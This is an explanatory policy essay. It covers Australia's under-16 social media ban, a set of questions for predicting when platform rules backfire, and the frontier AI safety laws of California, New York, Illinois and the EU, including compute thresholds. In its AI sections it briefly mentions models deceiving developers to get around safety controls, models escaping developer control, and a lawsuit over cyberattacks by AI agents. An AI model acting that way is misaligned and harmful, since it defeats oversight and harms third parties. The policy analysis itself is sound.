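Surveys in Australia did ask children themselves. Since 10 December 2025, the country has required large social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from having an account. Companies can be fined up to A$50 million, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty.

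The online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before or around the start of the ban and again about three months later. The results appear in the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026):

| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
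| Children who had used Reddit (restricted) | 6.1% | 9.4% |
| Children who had used Pinterest (not on the regulator's list) | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Children who had used BeReal (not on the regulator's list) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Accounts fell more than use did, partly because children can watch some platforms without logging in or borrow someone else's account. Some children moved to Pinterest and BeReal, and children also used messaging services and online games more often. These shifts were small, perhaps because most children had not needed to move. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had wrongly estimated their age. Another common explanation was that the account already listed them as 16 or over.

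Fear of fines had clearly not made the platforms remove every doubtful account. The "reasonable steps" standard, like NetzDG's "systematic" failures standard, allows for individual mistakes. Platforms also lose a user each time they close an account. The regulator was only beginning to move toward enforcement when it ran the second survey.

A separate study by the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. These figures suggest more evasion than the regulator's survey, though the two asked different questions. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and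 rose among those over 16, whom the ban did not cover. If younger teenagers' use would otherwise have risen too, the ban reduced it by more than the before-and-after figures suggest.

The clearest warning sign is the rise in parents who did not know their child was using social media. The rise occurred only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12. Some children may have begun hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed that the ban had ended it. Either would leave those children with less supervision, harming the group the law is meant to protect. But the share of children who said most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. Supporters hoped for this kind of change, because a child who stays off social media misses less when friends are off it too.

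Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but three months of weak enforcement could hardly have produced much. Stricter age checks would close more accounts, but they would also give children more reason to go elsewhere. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* reports that 75% of children aged 10 to 15 surveyed in the six weeks before the ban said they intended to keep using social media. If the regulator enforces proper age checks only on the largest platforms, smaller services will probably gain many more children than they have so far.

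## Which features of a rule predict that it will backfire?

Google News left Spain because it earned nothing there that could cover a fee. Websites hid the "reject" button because they make more money when visitors agree to tracking. Lawmakers could have foreseen both by asking how the companies were likely to respond. Five questions of this kind cover most of the harm that platform laws have done. A "yes" to any of them suggests that the rule may backfire but doesn't prove that it will.

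### Is leaving cheaper than complying?

A company will leave if the law costs it more than it would lose by dropping the product. Lawmakers can estimate that loss by checking whether the product carries advertising and what the company did when another country passed a similar law. A regulator could get a better estimate from an experiment, such as requiring a social network to hide news from a random 1% of users for three months and measuring how much less they used the service. The company's threat to leave is weak evidence, because a company that plans to stay has the same reason to make it.

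Lawmakers also need to know whether the people a law is meant to help depend on the product it could drive away. Spanish publishers needed the readers that Google News sent them, so its exit hurt them. Pornhub's exit from a state is less of a problem for a legislator who wants to keep children away from pornography.

One remedy is to charge the company whether or not it offers the product, as Australia's 2026 news law does. Another is to let the company settle for less than the product is worth to it, as Australia's 2021 code did.

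### Is the cost of compliance mostly fixed?

Lawmakers can find out how much of a draft law's compliance cost is fixed by asking firms of different sizes what they would spend, and checking the answers against quotes from the lawyers and auditors who would do the work. Suppose a firm with €1 million in revenue would spend €60,000 a year, and a firm with €101 million would spend €560,000. The extra €100 million in revenue adds €500,000 in costs, or €5,000 per million. So €5,000 of the small firm's cost depends on its revenue, and the other €55,000 is fixed. Compliance would take 6% of the small firm's revenue and about 0.55% of the large firm's.

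Lawmakers can exempt small firms or have the government pay for the expensive parts of compliance. But small firms can also do harm, and an exemption gives a firm just below the size limit a reason to stay below it.

When a rule imposes high fixed costs, the resulting loss of competition is usually a side effect. It is a backfire if the rule was meant to increase competition, or if the people the rule protects depend on small firms that leave the market.

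### Does the rule punish one kind of error far more than the other?

The text of a bill gives the maximum fine for each kind of error, but companies respond to the fine they expect. Estimating that fine requires knowing how often the regulator has fined anyone, and how much. Very harsh penalties can lower the expected fine. Grabosky notes in *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention* (1996) that when English law prescribed death for a great many offences, juries and judges became reluctant to convict.

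Lawmakers should also ask who is harmed by the mistakes a rule doesn't penalize. Grabosky, an Australian criminologist, gives the example of severe fines for employers who hire illegal immigrants. The fines are partly meant to protect legal workers' jobs. But an employer who is unsure about someone's papers can avoid any risk of a fine by hiring nobody from an ethnic minority, and many of the people turned away will be legal workers.

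Before the law takes effect, a trial could measure how much the penalties change decisions. The staff who will apply the rule could decide a set of test cases with known answers, once under the proposed penalties and once without. If the penalties make the staff much more cautious, lawmakers can limit fines to repeated failures, as Germany's NetzDG did, or give people a cheap way to appeal.

### Can someone who doesn't share the goal comply on paper?

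In 2009 an outbreak of salmonella in the United States killed nine people and sickened about 700. As van der Heijden (2022), in *Regulatory failure*, explains, the rules let food producers test a contaminated batch again and again until a test came back clean. Suppose a test misses the bacteria 10% of the time. A producer who tests a contaminated batch once has a 10% chance of a clean result. The chance of at least one clean result in *n* tests is

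1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 52% after seven tests and 90% after 22. Every certificate would be genuine, and the food would still be contaminated.

Japan's fuel-economy rules had a similar weakness because they set laxer standards for heavier cars. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that about 10% of cars on the Japanese market carried extra weight just to qualify for a laxer standard, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. Added weight makes a car burn more fuel, so for those cars the rules worked against their purpose. The rules may still have saved fuel overall if the other cars improved enough.

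The best way to find such a weakness is to hire a good engineer or lawyer to look for the cheapest way to pass. Lawmakers should worry most when the party that gains from passing also designs the form or chooses the sample. They can give that job to someone else, or count every test, not just the last. Japan could have set one standard for cars of all weights, though this would have been harder on makers of large cars.

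### Can the activity move somewhere harder to see?

Total harm rises only if the people who move become much more harmful. Grabosky gives two examples in which moving a problem makes things worse for someone. Better locks on new cars push thieves toward older, cheaper cars, whose owners are less able to afford the loss. New chimneys improved the air in Britain but sent acid rain to Scandinavia.

A rule is more likely to backfire if a substitute already exists, is easy to switch to and keeps fewer records. An earlier closure can also help predict the effect of a new one, as the move from Craigslist to Backpage was a warning of what closing Backpage would do. If some states adopt a law first, other states can track what people there search for to see whether they are looking for substitutes.

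Lawmakers can define the regulated activity by what a service does, so that a new site is covered as soon as it replaces an old one. If the alternatives are abroad, they can also let a provider that cooperates with the police stay in business under supervision, though that is hard to vote for when the provider makes money from a crime.

### How the platform laws score

The answers below are judgments about what a careful person could have known when each law passed, and some of the "partly" answers could reasonably be "yes" or "no".

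| Law | Leaving cheaper? | Costs mostly fixed? | One-sided penalty? | Paper compliance? | Can move out of sight? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's link fee, 2013 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Almost no income from Google |
| Spain's link fee, 2014 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Backfired |
| Australia's news code, 2021 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Worked for several years |
| Canada's Online News Act, 2023 | Meta yes, Google no | No | No | No | No | Backfired for local outlets that relied on Facebook |
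| Cookie consent | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Slightly more control over tracking |
| GDPR: websites and vendors | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Small privacy gain, partly temporary |
| GDPR: small app developers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Some privacy gained, unknown loss of apps |
| NetzDG | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Worked |
| FOSTA | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No restitution by 2021, effect on finding victims unclear |
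| US age-verification laws | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Effect on children unknown |
| Australia's under-16 ban | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Somewhat fewer accounts after three months |

The number of "yes" answers doesn't predict whether a rule will backfire. Spain's law has only one and backfired most clearly, while the under-16 ban has two and has modestly reduced the number of accounts so far.

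The first column is the most useful for predicting a backfire. In six of the 11 rows, leaving was cheaper than complying for at least one important company or group of developers. Of those six laws, Spain's backfired, Canada's backfired for part of the group it was meant to help, Germany's achieved almost nothing, and the results of the other three are uncertain. In the five rows with a "no" in that column, no law backfired for most of the people it was meant to help. The other four questions were mostly useful for identifying side effects and weak results.

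### Where the questions would have predicted wrongly

A one-sided penalty pushes companies toward a rule's goal and then past it, so it usually harms something other than the goal. It harms the goal itself when over-caution hurts the protected group, as when employers turn away legal workers. In 2017, someone who looked only at NetzDG's maximum fine of €50 million would have answered "yes" to the third question and probably expected a backfire. That would have been a mistake, partly because the fine applied only to systematic failures, and partly because even networks that deleted far too much would also have deleted more illegal posts, which was the law's goal.

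The first question would have led to a wrong forecast for Australia's code. In February 2021 Facebook had already blocked news there, so leaving looked cheaper than complying, and the obvious forecast was a repeat of what happened in Spain. The government then amended the bill. The five questions assume that a draft is final, but lawmakers who can still change it may get a much better result than the draft suggests.

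A forecast for Canada based on Australia's experience would also have been wrong, so lawmakers have to ask the first question separately for each law and each platform.

Someone using the second question would have predicted that the GDPR would drive small website vendors out of business, but very few closed, and the legal risk that the third question covers mattered more. Someone using the fourth question would have correctly predicted that websites would comply with cookie law on paper, but a forecast that people would end up with less control would have been wrong for most people.

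### What earlier theories add

Sunstein described several kinds of self-defeating rule in a 1990 article, *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State*. The five questions above cover some of them. Very strict rules can lead to too little regulation because officials avoid enforcing them, and forced disclosure can leave people less informed, as with a cookie banner that lists 315 companies. The questions don't cover strict rules for new products, which can keep older and more dangerous ones in use. If pollution limits make new cars expensive, for example, people drive their old cars for longer. Lawmakers should therefore also ask what people will use instead if a rule makes the new product expensive or slow to arrive.

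Grabosky's 1995 article, *Counterproductive Regulation*, is about business rules. The 1996 chapter on crime prevention uses a broader idea of failure, which includes programmes whose side effects cancel most of their benefits. It also covers people who resist a rule because they resent it. Grabosky cites a study of nursing homes by Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite, in which inspectors who made threats sometimes got less compliance. A proposed ban can also increase what it is meant to reduce. For example, people may rush to buy guns before a restriction takes effect.

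The five questions would have missed one of Grabosky's examples, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study. This program near Boston gave boys at risk of delinquency tutoring, health care, counselling and help for their families. Participants and staff praised it. When Joan McCord compared the boys with a control group decades later, those who had received help were more likely to have committed crimes and had worse outcomes for alcoholism, mental illness and mortality. McCord's possible explanations included dependence on the help and resentment when it ended. Nobody was evading a rule or protecting a profit, so the answer to all five questions would have been no.

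*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, looks at the wording of rules. Lawmakers often can't write their real purpose into a rule, so they substitute a proxy that is easier to measure. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a proxy for driving safely. A rule is misspecified when its proxy fails to serve the purpose. Such a rule may be overinclusive, covering things it should leave alone, or underinclusive, missing things it should cover.

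Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was too narrow. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders and required royalties on the equipment, but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. In 1999 a court ruled that the maker of an early MP3 player owed no royalties, because the device copied music from a computer.

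Unlike paper compliance, this can happen without anyone trying to get round the rule, because the proxy can go out of date. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", defined as machines that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. Ordinary computers got faster, so the government raised the limit repeatedly, and by the end of 2000 it was 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. By then people could also link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept using this kind of limit until 2006.

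The five questions assess a rule as it stands when it passes, and the supercomputer limit would have done fairly well at that point. Lawmakers would have to ask them again on a schedule. The article recommends regular reviews, faster ways to update rules and a clear statement of purpose in each rule's text. It also notes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality, so they can comply with a review requirement without serving its purpose.

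### Steamboats, meat and red flags

A fairer test uses laws that played no part in choosing the questions. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a student article in the Washington University Law Review, examines several from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Lindsey uses them to criticise SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

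In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a law that July requiring steamboats to be licensed by inspectors appointed by local judges. The law told inspectors to make sure boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but defined neither word. It also barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, which excluded many of the people who understood them.

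The answer to the fourth question is clearly "yes" here, because an owner wanted a licence and a lenient inspector could grant one without making the boat any safer. The other answers are mostly "no", so the forecast is a weak law rather than a backfire, which seems right. The *Henry Clay* was carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats when it was wrecked in 1852, and at least 70 people died. Lindsey infers from the officers' acquittals that an inspector had approved the boat. Lindsey also notes that the law promised only "better" security for passengers, so it may have achieved what it promised. A list of disasters isn't enough to tell, because judging the law would require accident rates with and without it.

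Congress passed a second law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* was lost. It specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and made pilots and engineers get licences. Steamboats became safer, according to Lindsey, but local officials still ran the inspections and no rule banned racing. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded, killing over 1,700 people. It was overloaded, with more than 2,400 aboard, and was running on a badly repaired boiler. A third law in 1871 created a national inspection service and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. This change to who inspected and what they could stop follows from the fourth question, and Congress did not need another large reform of steamboat safety afterwards.

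The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 had a similar weakness. It required honest lists of ingredients, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that it did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure. A manufacturer could therefore keep selling a useless remedy as a cancer cure if the label listed its ingredients accurately. Here too, the forecast of a weak law matches what happened.

The second question matters more for the Meat Inspection Act of the same year. Large meatpackers opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* destroyed public trust in their products, then supported it on condition that taxpayers paid for it. Lindsey argues that small competitors still faced compliance costs and new barriers to entry. If so, less competition was a side effect of a law that may well have made meat safer. But taxpayer funding should have reduced the fixed cost for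 everyone, and the argument relies mainly on historians who were already critical of the period's reforms. This case is therefore only weak evidence that the question helps predict backfire.

Britain's Red Flag Acts are the best-known example of a technology law gone wrong. The 1865 Act limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the same rules applied to the one-ton motor cars of the 1880s and 1890s. Parliament dropped the flag requirement and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896.

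Leaving was plainly less of a burden than complying, because a car that had to follow a man on foot was hardly worth building and inventors could work in France or Germany. Each vehicle also required wages for three people, a fixed cost that hurt small cars most. The answers to the questions therefore predict that the car industry would go elsewhere. Many people have said it did, but Lindsey declines to try to prove that Britain lost its lead because of the Acts.

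Even if they did, the law's stated concern was accidents and frightened horses, and it probably prevented some of both. The lost industry would be a very large side effect rather than a backfire. The carriage operators and railway companies that had lobbied for the Act got what they wanted. Ayrton, a member of Parliament, made a better case for a backfire in 1865. He argued that slow engines would block traffic more than fast ones, and that ten miles an hour might be better than two in London. Nobody seems to have measured whether he was right.

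### How far to trust the questions

The questions predicted the outcomes of these older laws reasonably well. But Lindsey chose the laws as examples of regulation going wrong, so they can't show how often the same warning signs appear in laws that work.

Nobody has real figures for how often laws with a given feature backfire, but suppose a country passes 100 laws and 10 of them backfire. Leaving was easy under eight of those 10, and also under 30 of the 90 that did not backfire. So eight of the 38 laws with easy exit backfired, or 21%, compared with two of the other 62, or about 3%. That difference makes the feature worth checking, even though most laws with it did not backfire. Someone who studied only the failures would find easy exit in 80% of them and might expect any law with this feature to backfire.

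Van der Heijden thinks academic research on government has the opposite bias and studies success too much, while journalists constantly report failure. He also finds that people who claim a regulatory failure often have no benchmark for it. Both biases can exist at once, and neither would give a fair sample of laws.

The table also has only 11 rows, several of them about related laws, while five questions with three possible answers each allow 243 combinations. A person who already knows the results can almost always find questions that fit so few cases. A real test would score laws before anyone knows how they turned out, and Australia's 2026 news law would be a good one to start with. The first question predicts that Meta will keep news links there, and the fourth predicts that platforms will look for the cheapest deals that count. If Meta blocks news in Australia anyway, the first question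 should get much less weight than the table gives it.

Finally, these questions cover only the harm a rule might cause and leave out the harm from having no rule. The 1906 food and drug law left out cosmetics, and toxic ones stayed on sale for decades. Steamboats were exploding before Congress regulated them. A bill with two or three bad answers may still be better than no law, and the comparison should include the people who will be hurt while lawmakers wait for a better draft.

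## What must frontier AI developers do, and are they like platforms?

Frontier AI developers already have legal duties in California and the European Union, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state laws mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. None sets a safety level that a model must reach before release. Proposals from 2026 would go further.

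The three state laws share two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or has started to. (A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would need about 3,200 years for this.) A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. This is where each law and proposal stood in early December 2026:

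| Law or proposal | Duty | Who it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Large developers; incident reports from all frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | $1 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, but report incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | As in California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted |
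| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Enacted |
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
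| California SB 813 | None; developers may choose an assessment by an approved body | Volunteers | Approval criteria due 1 May 2027 | None for declining | Enacted, voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Register and meet independence standards | AI auditors | 2029 | None for developers | Enacted |
| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Publish a framework; hire a federally licensed auditor | Large developers | None yet | $1 million a day | Partly turned into a bill |
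| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Publish a framework, undergo audits, report incidents, obey emergency orders | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | None yet | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | In committee |
| California recommendations, November 2026 | Meet state safety standards, undergo verification, obey shutdown orders and limits on AI that designs AI | All AI developers for the basic standards | None yet | None yet | No bill yet |

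### What the state laws require

A large developer's safety framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it then applies. It must also cover the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the risks from models the company uses only internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

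The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to have outside biologists test every new model. If it skips the test, it breaks the law, but a company that never made the promise can skip the test legally. The first company can also drop its promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

The frameworks only have to cover catastrophic risks. All three laws define these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

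The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. In New York and Illinois, stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and so does a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, its developer could argue that the break-in was not reportable. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the main penalty sections in both states apply only to large developers.

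### Audits in New York and Illinois

The amended text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not require audits, though some accounts say it does. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor to check whether it follows its framework.

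Some of the confusion probably comes from the law's two versions. The governor signed the first in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes New York's law as covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train and harms to at least 100 people. Neither number is in the amended text, which uses the same thresholds as California's law.

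Illinois is the first state to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, and the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, though the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

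The Illinois law's framework duty also begins in 2028, but its sections on incident reports and model summaries set no later start date, so they apply from January 2027. Illinois will therefore require summaries of assessments made under a framework a year before it requires the framework itself. This should matter little in practice, because California and New York will both require a framework by then.

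### Europe's stricter rules

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American one, and no minimum revenue. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed a separate set of duties, those for high-risk AI systems.

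Europe's maximum fines are much larger. A developer with €50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in each of the three states. The Commission can also ask developers to withdraw a model and can fine those that refuse.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show compliance. To follow its safety chapter, developers must write a framework, use outside evaluators in many cases and report the most serious incidents within days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

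### Verification that developers can decline

California passed two laws in 2026 that prepare for audits without requiring them. SB 813 sets up a system for approving independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would assess AI models. An assessment could help a developer if someone later sues over harm from the model, because it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to speed up work on both laws, but developers can still ignore them.

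### The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, the federal government would license the organizations that audit large developers, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper.

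The draft would also override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. State laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum. House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

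The sponsors introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. An unsigned summary from PolicyRisk says the bill would allow emergency orders, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

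California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that each state can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of its own. In California and New York this option covers only incident reports, while in Illinois it also covers frameworks and audits. A federal law could therefore reduce duplicate paperwork without overriding state laws.

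### California's November recommendations

On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from state agencies and four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main ones. The state would set basic safety standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

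Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours, instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state might also assign auditors rather than let companies choose their own.

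Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, said the plan included a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's summary describes only a power to cap it, which officials might use lightly or never.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January. But California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so one passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. Starting sooner would generally require a two-thirds vote, a budget bill or emergency powers.

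### What developers share with platforms

A few large companies do most of the regulated work in both industries, and Google and Meta belong to both. These companies know much more about their products than regulators do. Canada's parliament couldn't see what news links were worth to Meta. New York's officials will learn what happened in a developer's internal tests mainly from the developer, and the published versions of its disclosures can leave out trade secrets and security details.

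Both industries also sell much the same product around the world, so a rule in one place can have effects elsewhere. After France fined Google over its cookie banner, Google added a "reject all" button across Europe. The effects of AI disclosure laws may spread even more easily because, as DLA Piper points out, once a developer publishes a document for one state, everyone can read it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

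The case for regulating frontier AI is stronger than it was for most platform rules, because a frontier model can hurt people who have never used it. Platform laws mostly protect people who use the platform or depend on it for business, and unhappy users can leave a social network. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, including one on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The victims of such attacks can't avoid them by cancelling a subscription.

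This also changes what happens when a company leaves. Google News's exit from Spain hurt publishers because they lost readers. If a developer withdrew a model from Illinois, residents would lose a useful product and would still be exposed to an attack by the same model running elsewhere.

The harm can also be severe enough to justify many false alarms. Suppose a developer finds a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and fixing it delays the release at a cost of $20 million. The fix prevents $100 million of damage on average, so it is worth making, even though 99 out of 100 such delays would prove unnecessary. A content-removal law with that error rate would look absurd. But if the chance of damage is 0.1%, the fix prevents only $10 million of damage on average, which is less than it costs. Severity alone can't settle the argument, because the result also depends on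 the probability of harm, and both sides can usually find an estimate that supports their position.

Little evidence exists to help them agree, since SB 53 has been in force for only 11 months and aims to prevent rare events. A developer will probably also write one framework for all its customers, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report published before SB 53 passed, drew on historical analysis and simulations as well as empirical research.

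The technology also changes faster than most platforms did. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but it takes effect 18 months later, and developers will have released several generations of models by then. California's experts recommended a much shorter deadline for incident reports before SB 53 was a year old.

Several developers have supported some of these laws, whereas Meta fought Canada's news law from the start. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. New York's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so its law required little new of them. Developers' support for a law is good evidence that they won't leave because of it, but weak evidence that it is well designed. Large meatpackers, for example, supported federal inspection once taxpayers were paying for it. Moses observes that AI companies tend to oppose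 letting the government shut down their models, so their support for disclosure rules is a poor guide to how they would respond to the November recommendations.

### Which platform lessons survive

The test for exit still applies, and it predicts that developers will not exit because of current state laws. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a first fine would be at most 0.2% of revenue, and large developers already do most of the required work. The prediction could change under laws that include licences, shutdown powers or payment duties, which might cost developers far more.

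Of the lessons from platform rules, the one about paper compliance applies best to frontier AI, because developers write their own safety frameworks just as websites designed their own consent banners. If anything, paper compliance is harder to detect with AI. Anyone can count the clicks it takes to refuse cookies, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer tested its model properly.

One-sided penalties should still make companies too cautious, though some of that extra caution may be justified when a mistake could kill people. The GDPR's lesson about small firms applies less directly, because the state laws' revenue threshold exempts them from the most expensive duties. Displacement remains a serious possibility, since a developer could keep a risky model for internal use or people could switch to an open-weight model from abroad. The state laws partly address internal use by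 requiring large developers to assess its risks and send summaries to officials.

Lawmakers can rely much less on fixing a bad rule after seeing its effects with frontier AI than with platforms. Google News returned to Spain after the country changed its law, eight years after the service had left. Changing an AI law after it failed to prevent a catastrophe would not undo the harm to the people it was supposed to protect. A law that drove careful developers out of the market might also do its damage before anyone had measured it.

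## Do the rules on who is covered create the wrong incentives?

Lawmakers have to decide which companies a frontier AI law covers. The three American state laws use training compute and revenue together. Other proposals use research spending, or whether a company trains a general model or builds products on someone else's. Companies can respond to any of these cutoffs by staying just below it, or by leaving the work to a firm on the other side.

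### What a compute threshold measures

Training a model means adjusting its parameters again and again as it processes text. The adjustments take additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens uses about

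6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

operations, which is the threshold in the state laws.

Lawmakers use total training compute as a proxy for danger because, for years, more compute reliably produced more capable models. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it was the most suitable way to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny. Regulators can also measure it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, who can't afford training runs that large.

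Compute could also give governments advance warning, because large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could also roughly predict a new model's abilities from the resources used to build it, as long as scale was the main source of progress.

### How capable models end up below the threshold

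In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. It performs better when it has more time to work on the problem, but this work happens after training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold. Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is half the threshold. If its users let it run 100 times longer on each question, it may solve problems it used to fail, but its training compute stays the same.

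*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) contains the most detailed criticism of compute thresholds. Dean Ball joined the White House science office before the paper appeared, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. They point out that OpenAI released a much smaller model, o1-mini, alongside o1. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Other leading developers soon did the same. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and such a system is not necessarily safer than one large model just because each part took less training.

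Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to get a capable model with little compute. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a large model and has it write solutions to millions of problems. The developer could then train a small model on those solutions with 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold. Whether the small model is covered may depend on whether the law also counts the compute used to produce the solutions. Another company that collected the solutions through the large model's public service might never come near the threshold itself.

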